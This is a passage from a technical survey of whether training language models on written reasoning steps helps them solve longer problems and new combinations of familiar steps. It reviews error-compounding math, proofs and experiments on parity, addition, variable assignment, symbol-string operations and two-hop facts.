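Cutting the error rate per step by a factor of ten lets the model handle chains about ten times as long with the same overall accuracy. The table can also help interpret experimental results. A model that scores 90 percent on 10-step problems and 37 percent on 100-step problems could be performing each step equally well in both cases, even though the drop looks like a failure to generalise. If it scores far below 37 percent on the 100-step problems, something about the longer problems is probably making the individual steps harder.

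The calculation assumes that every step is equally accurate, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. Liang and colleagues construct a task in which all three assumptions hold. Each step goes wrong independently with probability p, and the first error sets a marker in the state that makes every later output wrong. The chance of a wrong answer after T steps is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^T, which is close to Tp while Tp is small. So on some tasks the error does grow with T, as their bound allows.

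Step errors lower accuracy on long problems less when they are concentrated in a few problems than when they are spread across many. If a model gets every step wrong on 1 percent of problems and every step right on the rest, its accuracy per step is 0.99, but it solves 99 percent of problems at any length.

In some tasks, errors can cancel. In the parity scratchpad, a second mistaken flip undoes the first, so the final answer is right whenever the number of mistakes is even. If each step has an independent error rate of ε, the answer after T steps is right with probability (1 + (1 − 2ε)^T)/2. For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, that is about 57 percent, while the probability of making no mistakes is about 37 percent. Because parity is a yes-or-no question, 57 percent is only slightly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

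Language models can also become less accurate after a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that the more errors a model had made in earlier turns, the less accurate it was at a given later turn. Larger models also showed this effect. However, "thinking" models from the Qwen3 family, which reason at length before they answer, had stable accuracy at turn 100 regardless of the earlier error rate. The effect makes recovery less likely but doesn't change the probability of a flawless chain, because it begins only after the first mistake. *LEAD* (2026) also describes a "no-recovery bottleneck" and reports that accuracy drops rapidly over long sequences of steps, even when each step is simple. It adds that larger models perform single steps more accurately, but their errors still compound.

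### Errors that fade, add up or grow

So far, we have treated each step as either right or wrong. When the state consists of numbers, an error also has a size, and the next step can make it larger or smaller. In the simplest case, each step multiplies the existing error by r and adds a new error of 0.01.

| Value of r | Error after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | About 1,400 |

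With r = 0.9, old errors fade and the total stays bounded. With r = 1, they persist and the total grows steadily. With r = 1.1, each step magnifies the earlier errors and the total grows exponentially. Each step adds the same new error in all three cases, so a test of single steps from correct states would not distinguish them.

Zhang and colleagues derive the same three kinds of growth in a more general setting. They divide the final risk into the error the model would make on the last step if all the earlier steps were correct, and the error added by following its own steps. They prove that the second part can be arbitrarily large even when the first is zero and the model is always close to the truth. Ruling this out requires that small changes have limited effects on the loss, on the model's answers, and on the rule that chooses the next step. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning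 via Error Amplification* (2026) gives a related bound for language models. It replaces the single number r with matrices that measure how strongly a small change in the input to each step affects later output.

Liang and colleagues do not need this stability condition because their model writes discrete tokens and always picks the most probable one. A slight error in the probabilities usually leaves the written token unchanged, so the next step starts from exactly the right state. If a model instead passes a vector of numbers from step to step, a slight error in the vector is passed on too.

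Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) analyse a model of this second kind in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*. Each problem gives L examples of a linear relationship, y = w·x plus noise, where x and w each contain D numbers. The task is to estimate w. The worked steps come from gradient descent, which starts with an estimate of zero and repeatedly adjusts it to fit the L examples better. The training set contains K of these steps for each of M problems.

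A one-layer attention model takes only the L examples and the current estimate as input, and learns to produce the next estimate. This state is sufficient because gradient descent does not use earlier estimates. At test time, the model applies its learned update t times, where t can be much larger than K.

Two ratios determine what happens in the long run when D, L and M are large and the gradient steps are small. The context ratio α = L/D is the number of examples per unknown weight. The training budget φ = M(K − 1)/D is the number of useful worked steps per unknown weight. The formula uses K − 1 rather than K because the first step always starts from zero, so the model can't learn from it how the update should depend on the current estimate.

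| Context ratio | Training budget | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Any | φ above both 1 and 1/α | The model reproduces gradient descent |
| α < 1 | φ between φ₊ and 1/α | The error stays bounded |
| α < 1 | φ between φ₋ and φ₊ | The error grows exponentially |
| α < 1 | φ below φ₋ | The squared error grows as t² |
| α > 1 | φ below 1 | The squared error grows as t² |

The thresholds φ₋ and φ₊ depend on α. In the top row, the model has learned the true update from a few steps per problem and can continue well beyond them, which is the relevant kind of length generalisation here.

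When α is above 1, the recovery condition comes from counting equations. The model has D² numbers to learn, and each useful worked step supplies D equations, so M(K − 1) must exceed D. With 96 dimensions, that means more than 96 problems with two worked steps each, or more than 24 problems with five. Longer solutions can therefore make up for fewer problems if their steps differ enough to add information. Shorter contexts raise the requirement, so if α is 0.5, the budget φ must exceed 2.

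#### Accumulation and amplification

Takanami and Pehlevan distinguish two ways that long runs fail, and both appear in the estimate z along a single direction. Each step of correct gradient descent changes z to (1 − ηh)z + ηc, where η is the step size and c and h come from the examples. As z approaches c/h, the correction shrinks to zero and the estimate settles.

In *error accumulation*, the model has not learned to subtract the part that depends on z. It updates z to z + ηc, adding the same amount at every step. After t steps the estimate is ηct, and the squared error grows as t². When α is above 1, this happens in directions that the worked steps never covered.

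In *error amplification*, the model has learned to use z, but incorrectly. Its update is rz + ηc with |r| > 1, so each step magnifies z and the output grows exponentially.

Neither kind of growth occurs if c is zero in the faulty directions. With fewer examples than dimensions, the examples may contribute nothing in those directions, so an imperfect model can have a bounded error.

#### Why more worked steps can make things worse

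When α is below 1, raising the training budget takes the model through all four regimes in order: quadratic growth, exponential growth, bounded error and recovery. At the first transition, training on more worked steps makes the model much less accurate on long runs.

With very little training, the model barely uses its current estimate and adds nearly the same correction each time. With more training, it starts to use the estimate, but when the context is short, several update rules fit the data, and the one it learns amplifies errors. Takanami and Pehlevan compare this to teaching someone to sort using only lists without duplicates. "Sort the list" and "remove duplicates, then sort" both fit every example, and they give different results only on lists with repeats, such as 1, 2, 2, 3. With enough worked steps from enough different contexts, only the correct update fits the data.

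The exact analysis fixes all but one matrix of the model's weights, so Takanami and Pehlevan also trained full versions of two models, one with linear attention and one with two heads of standard softmax attention. They used 32 dimensions, 24 examples per problem and two worked steps. In both models, long-run error was fairly low at small budgets, grew rapidly with depth at intermediate ones, and became stable at large ones. The boundary between accumulation and amplification was less clear with softmax attention, because the effect of a small error depends on the current estimate and can change during a run.

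In an earlier paper, *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026), Takanami and Pehlevan also studied a version of the model trained without worked steps. They found that when pretraining or context was limited, longer reasoning tended to amplify errors or brought no further benefit.

Gradient descent on a linear problem is a special case because a correct update shrinks earlier errors, whereas a wrong digit in the result of a long addition stays wrong. Even so, the dip at intermediate budgets shows that judging step supervision from a single amount of training data can be misleading.

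### What trained Transformers provably learn

In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove that gradient descent can find a function for computing each step that also works on longer problems. They study chains of variables in a format called LEGO. For example, the values might be the numbers 0 to 5 arranged in a circle, and a problem might state that b is 3 places on from a, that c is 5 places on from b, and that a is 2. The model writes the value of each variable in turn: a = 2, b = 5, c = 4.

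To take a step, the model has to find the clause with the next action and the clause with the current value, then combine them. It has one layer and no positional encoding. Its attention learns to find the two clauses by matching variable names, and its feed-forward part learns to apply the action.

How far the learned procedure extends depends on the actions.

| | Rotations of a circle | All permutations of n values |
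|---|---|---|
| Number of actions that take one given value to another | 1 | (n − 1)!, or 24 when n = 5 |
| Lengths covered by the theorem | Up to order d^c after training on one and two steps, for some c between 0 and 1 | Twice the longest training length |
| Experiment after training on 5 steps | Nearly perfect up to 160 steps | Only a modest extension |

Here d is the size of the vocabulary, which is mostly variable names. The theorem describes what happens as d grows and does not give a value for c, so it can't predict the maximum length for a particular network.

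The difference comes from how precisely the attention mechanism learns to select clauses. With rotations, only one action leads from the current value to the correct next value, so attention to any other action tends to increase the loss. With permutations of five values, a fifth of all actions lead to the correct next value. The network can attend partly to irrelevant clauses and still get the right answer, so the loss does less to sharpen its attention.

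This does little harm on short chains, but longer chains contain more irrelevant clauses. Suppose a share s of the attention goes to irrelevant clauses on a two-step chain. Ignoring constants, Huang and colleagues estimate that the share on a chain of L steps is L/(L + 1/s). If s is 1 percent, the share rises to about 9 percent at 10 steps and 50 percent at 100. If s is 0.01 percent, the share is about 1 percent at 100 steps. Two networks with these values of s may therefore both be almost perfect on the training problems but differ greatly in how far they generalise.

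For permutations, Huang and colleagues prove that a network can train itself to solve longer chains. In each round, it solves chains twice as long as those it was trained on, and these solutions become the training data for the next round. After a number of rounds proportional to log d, it can solve the longest chains that the number of variable names allows. In the experiment, the training length went from 5 to 10, 20 and 40 steps, and the final model matched the rotation model's performance up to 160 steps. The later rounds needed no correct solutions from outside, but they relied on the model's own solutions being right.

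The proof makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Each clause reaches the network as a single unit.
- The feed-forward part and the attention mechanism learn in separate stages.
- Only 2 of the 25 blocks of the attention matrix can change.
- The number of possible values grows far more slowly than the vocabulary.

The theorem also measures accuracy when the model is given correct earlier steps. The first-mistake argument extends it to a model working from its own steps, as long as the error per step is small compared with 1/L. The experiments measured the chance that a model working from its own steps gets every step right.

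In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) analyse an idealised form of training in which the learner finds a simple Transformer that fits all examples up to some length. With a fixed vocabulary and standard positional encodings, the chains of thought that their theory guarantees will generalise to longer inputs can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that already limits Transformers without steps. Written steps let a Transformer represent solutions to harder problems, but the theory does not guarantee that it will extend those solutions to every greater length.

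The barrier disappears if the vocabulary can grow with the problem. Kraus and colleagues prove that a Transformer can then learn to simulate any Turing machine and generalise to longer runs, if the steps are suitably formatted and each memory location has its own token. This probably explains why their result does not contradict that of Huang and colleagues, whose permutation problems are thought to lie outside TC⁰. In those problems, every step has its own variable name and the number of names grows with d, so the network can find the next clause by its name, however many other clauses surround it.

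## Do language models trained on written steps solve longer problems?

Language models trained on written steps can often solve problems a little longer than their training examples, where models trained only on answers fail. With most scratchpad formats, though, their accuracy collapses by the time problems are about twice as long as the training examples. The two early papers on this question reached opposite conclusions, probably in large part because their test problems exceeded the training length by different amounts.

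### Two extra digits

Nye and colleagues fine-tuned language models with between 2 million and 1 billion weights on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Some models learned to write the addition scratchpad and others to give only the answer. The researchers then tested them on 10,000 new sums in the same range, 1,000 sums of nine-digit numbers and 1,000 of ten-digit numbers. On the longer sums, answer-only models failed completely, while the accuracy of scratchpad models rose steadily with model size.

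Even the largest model trained only on answers had failed to learn addition within the training range, so it had no skill to apply to longer numbers. The comparison therefore does not show how well a model that had learned eight-digit addition from answers alone would handle longer numbers.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) come close to filling this gap in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They fine-tuned six pretrained models on 50,000 examples each of sums and their answers, and four learned to add reasonably well within the training range.

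| Model | Most digits in training | Accuracy within that range | One or two digits more | Three or four digits more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

So a model trained only on answers can learn addition and still fail on numbers one or two digits longer than those in its training data. This makes it more likely that the written steps helped the scratchpad models add nine- and ten-digit numbers. The evidence is indirect because Barman and colleagues did not train their models on addition scratchpads.

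The other experiments by Nye and colleagues did not test longer problems. A scratchpad raised a fine-tuned model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 31.8 to 50.7 percent, but the training and test polynomials had the same range of degrees and coefficients. On small artificial Python programs, accuracy rose from 20 to 41.5 percent, again without a change in length. For programs written by people, they counted only the 212 of 500 test tasks whose correct traces fitted in the model's output window, which excluded the longest traces.

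### Twice the length

Anil and colleagues tested models much further from their training data and found that scratchpad models failed in much the same way as answer-only ones. Their two tasks were parity and variable assignment, in which the model reads a short program and gives the final value of a variable. In the scratchpad, the model copies the program and adds the new value after each line.

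| Line of the program | Value written after it |
|---|---|
| `k = True` | True |
| `l = False` | False |
| `k = k and l` | False |
| `k = not k` | True |

They fine-tuned versions of LaMDA, a family of Google language models. For parity, the main text gives the training lengths as 10 to 21 bits, but the appendix gives them as 3 to 20. The test strings had up to 40 bits. For variable assignment, the training programs had 3 to 8 operations and the test programs had up to 19.

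The answer-only models, which had between 244 million and 64 billion weights, were all perfect or nearly perfect at the training lengths but deteriorated quickly on longer programs. The largest did no better than the smallest. For comparison, Anil and colleagues trained another model on programs whose lines they had shuffled, so that it could not learn to execute them in order. On long programs, it did about as well as the models trained on intact programs.

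In another test of answer-only training, every string had 30 bits, and the training strings contained 10 to 20 ones. The model was always right within this range and no better than guessing outside it. Anil and colleagues infer that it counted the ones all at once and learned which counts in the range were even, so it had no information about other counts, such as 25.

A scratchpad should prevent this, because the model has to write the running parity after each bit. The scratchpad models learned the training lengths almost perfectly, but their accuracy on longer strings and programs fell much as it had without steps. Larger models again did no better.

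Learning rate and batch size also affect length generalisation. In the answer-only parity experiments, models with the same architecture and data, and nearly the same loss on the training lengths, performed very differently on longer strings depending on these settings. A single training run is therefore weak evidence for or against length generalisation.

### Why the longer problems failed

Two simple explanations concern text length. The LaMDA models use a learned adjustment for the distance between tokens, and training on short strings may leave the adjustments for long distances untrained. The models also learn when to write the token that ends the output, so they might stop too soon.

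Anil and colleagues controlled for both by adding dummy tokens to the left and right of the input and the scratchpad. Every example then had the same number of tokens, and the bit needed for each step was always the same distance from where the model wrote that step. This helped, but the models still did badly on longer strings.

When a string was longer than any in training, the extra bits interfered with steps that did not use them, and the model made mistakes even in the early steps. If small errors were simply compounding, the first ten steps on a 40-bit string would be as accurate as the first ten on a 20-bit string, since they are the same calculation.

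Anil and colleagues tested this directly by hiding the irrelevant tokens. Suppose the input is 1 1 0 1 1 and the model has written 1 0 0 so far. To write the next step, it needs only the fourth bit, 1, and the latest parity, 0. When they hid both the other bits and the earlier parities, the model generalised perfectly to longer strings. Hiding the other bits made more difference than hiding the earlier parities.

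The mask does part of the task for the model, because a program has to select which bit to leave visible. The experiment shows that the model had learned how to update the parity but not how to find the next bit in a longer string. Someone who saw only the final answers might have concluded that it had not learned the step function at all.

Variable assignment probably adds further difficulties. In a theoretical analysis, Kraus and colleagues identify two obstacles to length generalisation: repeated copying and finding the last occurrence of a repeated item. The variable-assignment scratchpad involves both, since the model copies out the program and often has to find the latest of several values assigned to a variable.

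Even without written steps, help with locating digits can let a model solve longer problems. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B an explicit signal for each digit's column and trained it on answers only, with numbers of up to 20 digits. Its accuracy rose from 0 to 72.9 percent on numbers one or two digits longer, and from 0 to 34.2 percent on those three or four digits longer. The signal contained no information about carrying.

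### Worked examples in the prompt

The results were different when Anil and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt. They rewrote parity as a story about a coin, in which "Then Ward flips" stands for a 1 and "Then Son doesn't flip" for a 0. The solution states after each person whether the coin shows heads or tails. Given a few short examples and no fine-tuning on the task, a LaMDA model with 128 billion weights could write out solutions of up to 20 steps, with accuracy that stayed well above chance.

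Each step in the story has a number and a name, which appear in both the question and the solution. The model can use these labels to find its place, whereas the bits in the plain version have none. But the labels can't be the whole explanation, because when Anil and colleagues fine-tuned the model on coin stories without examples in the prompt, it improved overall but did worse than the original model on the longest stories. Fine-tuning with worked examples in each prompt improved accuracy on both short and long stories. The error rate per step then stayed roughly constant, so the remaining decline on long stories seems to occur because they have more steps where the model can make an error.

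Worked examples in the prompt made little difference to fine-tuning on variable assignment. Anil and colleagues suggest that these examples help only if the model can do the task reasonably well before fine-tuning, as it could with the coin story. To test this, they worded the coin problem more artificially, and the original model did badly on it. Fine-tuning with examples in the prompt then failed on longer problems too. They say the hypothesis needs more testing.

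Success with prompting also does not prove that a model is following the steps it writes. Barman and colleagues gave several recent models an explicit rule for adding two numbers column by column and asked them to write out every state. The table shows Qwen3-32B's accuracy on sums of 35-digit numbers with its "thinking" mode turned off.

| Prompt | Correct sums out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Give only the answer | 26 |
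| Plan and calculate step by step | 14 |
| Follow the supplied rule and write every state | 39 |

With the supplied rule, the model got 90 of the 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those came with a correct list of states. In one example, it wrote a string of zeros as the result so far and then gave the right sum. The model must often have reached its answer in some other way, so its accuracy is poor evidence about whether it can apply the written procedure to longer problems.

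### Reconciling the two papers

Nye and colleagues tested their models on numbers with up to 1.25 times as many digits as the longest training numbers. Anil and colleagues tested theirs on strings up to about 1.9 times as long as the longest training strings, and on programs up to about 2.4 times as long as the longest training programs. A newer experiment covers this whole range with one task and one type of model.

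Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained six-layer Transformers to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. For example, add(square(double(2)), 1) gives 4, then 6, then 7. The training solutions were up to 595 tokens long. One model wrote its solution as an ordinary chain of thought and kept all of it in context. The other solved each subproblem in a fresh context and passed only the answer back to the larger problem.

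| Length of solution, relative to the training limit | Ordinary chain of thought | Separate contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| More than 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

Guessing among ten digits would score about 10 percent. The ordinary model would appear to generalise fairly well if tested only on slightly longer problems, but hardly at all if tested at twice the length.

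The distances in the two older papers are not exactly comparable with these, because Yang and colleagues measure text length. Each line of the addition scratchpad repeats all the remaining digits, so by a rough count of digits and symbols, the scratchpad for a ten-digit sum is about 1.4 times as long as the one for an eight-digit sum. Based on the table, we would expect partial success at that distance.

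The tasks also differ in how hard it is to find the next piece of input. In the addition scratchpad, digits disappear once the model has used them, so the next two digits are always at the ends of the remaining numbers. In parity, the model has to find the next bit in a long, unchanging row of zeros and ones.

It is less clear why larger models did better in one paper but not the other. Perhaps size helps mainly when a model is already close to succeeding. At twice the training length, all the models may have been too far from success for size to matter.

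#### What the separate contexts change

Yang and colleagues trained both models to predict the same next tokens in the same solutions. The models differed only in which earlier text they had access to. The result therefore supports the masking experiment on parity, with the advantage that the model itself opens and closes the contexts. That model's accuracy fell on the longest problems, where some subproblems were longer than any in training.

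Yang and colleagues also prove that a model with a full view can imitate one with separate contexts using only slightly more layers and weights. The ordinary model could therefore represent the right rule, but in training it learned a different rule that fitted the same examples.

They explain this with a learner that always chooses the shortest rule consistent with its data. Suppose the task is to recognise strings of zeros followed by an equal number of ones, and the training set contains every string of up to four symbols. The only correct strings are 01 and 0011. A rule that lists those two can be simpler than one that compares the numbers of zeros and ones. It gives the right answer on every training example but wrongly rejects 000111. A long chain of thought offers many such shortcuts. For example, an intermediate value may happen to equal the final answer throughout the training set,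 so the model learns to copy it.

A preference for short rules is only a rough model of gradient descent, but it shows why perfect accuracy at the training lengths, even on new problems, is not enough to identify the rule a model has learned.

### Learning a task and extending it

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how many examples a network needs to learn to add a series of numbers modulo m, which is parity when m is 2. They then tested the network on series twice as long as the longest in training.

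A six-layer Transformer learned to compute the parity of 2- to 20-bit strings from 744 examples with written steps. When trained on answers only, it failed to learn the task even with all the available data. At twice the training length, however, the Transformers scored close to chance with or without steps, for every value of m from 2 to 100.

These Transformers seem to have learned each length more or less separately. For addition modulo 5, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared one model that learned all lengths from 2 to 10 with separate models that each learned one length. With written steps, the combined model needed about 3.6 times as many examples as all the separate models together. If the model had learned one reusable step, training on one length should have reduced the examples it needed for the others.

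Recurrent networks, which read input one token at a time and keep a running summary in a fixed-size vector, did much better when they gave the running total immediately after reading each number. In that format, they were almost perfect at twice the training length in most settings. When they had to read the whole series before writing all the totals, they failed on longer series too.

Both formats contained the same steps. In the successful one, each new number appeared just when the network needed it, so the network never had to search for it. Transformers did not benefit from this format, which suited recurrent networks, and they needed many more examples to learn from it. A recurrent network called an LSTM, trained only on answers, extended parity from 20 bits to 40, which the Transformers could not do with steps. Step supervision is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for length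 generalisation, and its effect depends on the network and on where the steps appear.

### Moving the point of failure

Barman and colleagues also compared training with and without written traces. The model reads a series of positive and negative numbers and after each one decides whether all the numbers so far are positive. For the series 4, 9, −2, 7, the trace contains the following.

| State before | Number read | State after |
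|---|---|---|
| True | 4 | True |
| True | 9 | True |
| True | −2 | False |
| False | 7 | False |

The model then answers: true, true, false, false. Under what Barman and colleagues call direct supervision, the model learns to give this list without the trace.

They trained four eight-layer Transformers from scratch, combining each type of training with two ways of calculating attention. Each model trained for 4,000 steps on batches of 64 series. The training series had 1 to 40 numbers, and the test series had 10 to 100. The models trained on traces applied the rule correctly to longer series than the models trained directly did, but beyond some length their accuracy also collapsed.

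In direct supervision here, the list of answers already contains the state after every number, so this is not quite answer-only training. The trace adds a copy of each number next to the states before and after it. The benefit may therefore come from making the model find and copy the next number before it updates the state, which would fit the evidence from parity.

The trace also makes the text much longer. A series of 40 numbers takes about 360 tokens with its trace and answer, and a series of 100 takes about 900. The model has to work at positions in the text that it never reached in training. Without the trace, the same series take about 80 and 200 tokens.

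Barman and colleagues connect the remaining failure to a philosophical argument by Saul Kripke. Kripke describes an operation called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only added numbers below 57, their past answers don't show whether they were using "plus" or "quus". Similarly, traces of up to 40 steps are consistent with many rules that differ at step 41.

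The argument does not explain why Transformers in particular tend to learn the wrong rule, because it applies equally to recurrent networks, which extended the right rule in the modular addition tests.

Models sometimes seem to learn the length of the solution as part of the rule. Zhao and colleagues trained models on four-letter strings and tested them on strings of other lengths. Accuracy fell as the difference in length grew, and the models added or removed tokens to make their reasoning as long as it had been in training.

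Evidence from larger pretrained models is harder to interpret. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Base, fine-tuned on bracket strings of up to 40 symbols, was highly accurate at those lengths, but its accuracy fell to near 50 percent at 20,480 symbols. The training did not include written steps, and these test strings were 512 times as long as the longest training strings.

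Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that Transformers have a built-in limit on how long they can keep track of a changing state. They tested models on puzzles that require finding a series of moves to turn one arrangement into another. GPT-4o solved 78 percent of puzzles that needed 10 moves and 34 percent of those that needed 30. Fine-tuning on the shortest solutions raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

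This is weak evidence for a fixed limit. The model has to search for the right moves as well as keep track of their effects, and a finished solution does not show how to search. The experiment also did not train on short puzzles and test on long ones, so it provides little evidence about whether practised steps carry over to longer problems. Logical proofs also require search, and Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) found in *Boule or Baguette?* that the effect of written steps on them depends on the structure of the problems.

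## Can models combine familiar steps in new ways?

Models trained on written steps can often carry out combinations of operations that never occurred together in training, while models trained only on answers rarely can. One well-known study found that step-trained models fail at this almost completely, but its models were trained on at most three combinations of two operations. This lack of variety probably explains much of the disagreement with other results.

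### Five operations on a string of symbols

Liang and colleagues tested their error bound on a puzzle they call Atom-Task. Each problem gives a string of Greek letters and a list of operations to apply in order. The five operations are:

- *reverse* the string
- *substitute* each letter with its partner (α with β, γ with δ, ε with ω)
- *duplicate* every letter
- *deduplicate*, which removes consecutive repeats
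- *rotate*, which moves the first letter to the end

At each step, the model writes the remaining operations, the current string and the new string. For the string α γ, a three-step solution contains this information:

| Remaining operations | Current string | New string |
|---|---|---|
| duplicate, reverse, substitute | α γ | α α γ γ |
| reverse, substitute | α α γ γ | γ γ α α |
| substitute | γ γ α α | δ δ β β |

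Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model with about 4 billion weights. Each training set contained about 5,000 individual steps, arranged in chains of different lengths. Each five-step chain in the mixed set used at most two different operations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 new problems of each length.

| Training problems | Model writes | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
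|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Steps | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Three steps | Steps | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three and five steps | Steps | 100 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| One step | Answer only | 10.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Three steps | Answer only | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| Three and five steps | Answer only | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

After training on three-step chains, the model that wrote out its steps solved 79 percent of nine-step problems, while the answer-only model solved 5 percent. The answer-only model had learned three-step problems moderately well, so it had some skill to extend to longer ones. Step supervision also needed far less data. With a tenth of the three-step chains, the model that wrote out its steps still solved 78 percent of five-step problems and 59 percent of seven-step problems.

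These scores match those Liang and colleagues report for prompts with one worked example. Without the example, accuracy at seven steps fell from 89 to 83 percent. An example in the prompt may also explain how a model trained only on single steps could write out a chain at all.

#### What the scores imply about each step

Solving the earlier formula p^T for p, again assuming independent errors, gives these accuracies per step for the model trained on three-step chains:

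| Steps in the chain | Accuracy on the chain | Implied accuracy per step | Chain accuracy if steps stayed as reliable as in three-step chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 95.7% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| 7 | 88.9% | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 97.5% | 98.0% |

The implied error rate per step rises from about 0.2 to 2.5 percent as the chains get longer, so the steps in long chains are not fully familiar. If the rate had stayed constant, compounding errors would have lowered accuracy very little.

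The format suggests two reasons. A nine-step problem starts with a list of nine operations, but the training problems listed at most three. Long chains can also contain longer strings, because each *duplicate* operation doubles a string's length. Adding the five-step chains to the training set raised the implied accuracy per step on nine-step problems to 98.9 percent. Those chains used few different operations, so they probably helped mainly by making long lists more familiar.

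#### An operation that never appeared in a chain

The longer problems are also new combinations, but they differ from the training problems in length as well. To test combination more directly, Liang and colleagues left one operation out of every multi-step training problem and included it only in single-step problems. The new training set had 4,000 one-step, 600 three-step and 400 five-step problems.

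| Operation left out of the chains | 5 steps, written steps | 5 steps, answer only | 9 steps, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 97.1% | 30.3% | 87.1% |
| Rotate | 91.9% | 35.6% | 80.1% |
| Deduplicate | 93.3% | 16.9% | 76.7% |
| Substitute | 90.7% | 21.4% | 70.7% |
| Duplicate | 84.8% | 17.2% | 66.7% |

Some test chains may not have contained the missing operation. But if the operations were random and equally likely, only about 13 percent of nine-step chains would lack it, too few to explain the high scores. The model had learned to use an operation in a chain after seeing it only in isolation.

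#### Removing the written state

Liang and colleagues then shortened the written steps by leaving out the list of remaining operations and the current string. Averaged over the five held-out-operation tests, accuracy fell only from 97 to 96 percent at three steps, but from 85 to 68 percent at seven. The results also became erratic. With *substitute* held out, the seven-step scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across three training runs.

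Liang and colleagues take this to confirm that each state must contain everything the next step needs. However, the shortened format lost no information, since the question still listed the operations and each step's output served as the next step's input. The model had to work out for itself how far down the list it was. As in the earlier parity experiments, part of the difficulty lies in finding the right input for a step.

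Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 30,000 school mathematics problems from MetaMathQA and tested it on GSM8K, a benchmark of word problems. The model scored 79 percent after training on written solutions and 19 percent after training on answers alone, compared with 64 percent before fine-tuning. Accuracy with written solutions hardly changed when they chose training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer. MetaMathQA and GSM8K are closely related, so this is a mild shift and only weak evidence about whether models can combine familiar steps in new ways.

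### Joining two facts

A new combination can also consist of facts. If a model has learned that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and that Warsaw is in Poland, it can answer the question "Which country was Marie Curie born in?" This is a two-hop question, and Warsaw is the *bridge entity* that links the two facts.

Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, built an artificial world with 2,000 entities and 200 relations and trained eight-layer Transformers on it from scratch. Every fact appeared in training, but they kept 5 percent of the facts out of the two-hop training questions. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test questions joined two of these facts, so the model had learned both but had never used either in a chain.

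Answer-only models eventually solved new two-hop questions about the other 95 percent of facts, after training continued long after they had memorised the examples. They never solved questions about the set-aside facts, even after millions of training steps. Models that learned to write the bridge entity before the answer became almost perfect on the first kind of question within about 4,000 steps, and Yao and colleagues report near-perfect results on the set-aside facts as well.

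#### What happens inside the network

Yao and colleagues used two methods to find where the networks perform each lookup. With the *logit lens*, they passed the vector at an intermediate layer through the network's output stage to see which token it most resembled. With *causal tracing*, they replaced a vector with one from a run on a different input and checked whether a later result changed.

In the answer-only model, the bridge entity appeared at layer 5, and the layers above it looked up the second fact. The network must therefore be able to retrieve facts in its upper layers. Training did not require the set-aside facts to be available there, because they never formed the second half of a training question. Yao and colleagues describe the problem as a mismatch in how different layers represent the same entity.

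A model trained on steps writes the bridge entity (the answer to the first lookup) as a token, which then passes through the network from the first layer. The second lookup can therefore use the same layers as the first. Causal tracing showed that the second lookup depends only on the bridge entity and the second relation, much as in a question about a single fact.

The bridge entity now appeared at layer 3 for familiar facts and layer 5 for set-aside ones. Written steps give each lookup its own pass through the network, so a two-layer model was enough to learn the task.

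Yao and colleagues also ran the trained layers twice in a row with a blank symbol in place of the bridge entity, and the network could still predict the final entity. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from using the same weights for both lookups, and that writing the bridge entity is one way to make the network do so.

Mistakes in the worked steps did limited damage in both experiments. On Atom-Task, corrupting 20 percent of the training steps had no clear effect on accuracy. In the two-hop task, the model was largely unaffected when fewer than 20 percent of the training questions had a wrong final entity. Replacing both the bridge and the final entity did much more harm, even at rates of 5 and 10 percent.

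### A task that steps did not solve

In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training on four tasks. They trained 12-layer Transformers from scratch on facts about 1,000 artificial entities. The multi-step training questions involved 90 percent of the entities, and the OOD questions involved the rest. Again, the models had learned all the single facts they needed.

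| Task | Answer accuracy, written steps | Answer accuracy, answer only | Intermediate steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest of 3 values | 96% | 91% | 95% |
| Sort 3 entities by value | 92% | 18% | 99% |
| Sort 4 entities by value | 83% | 4% | 98% |
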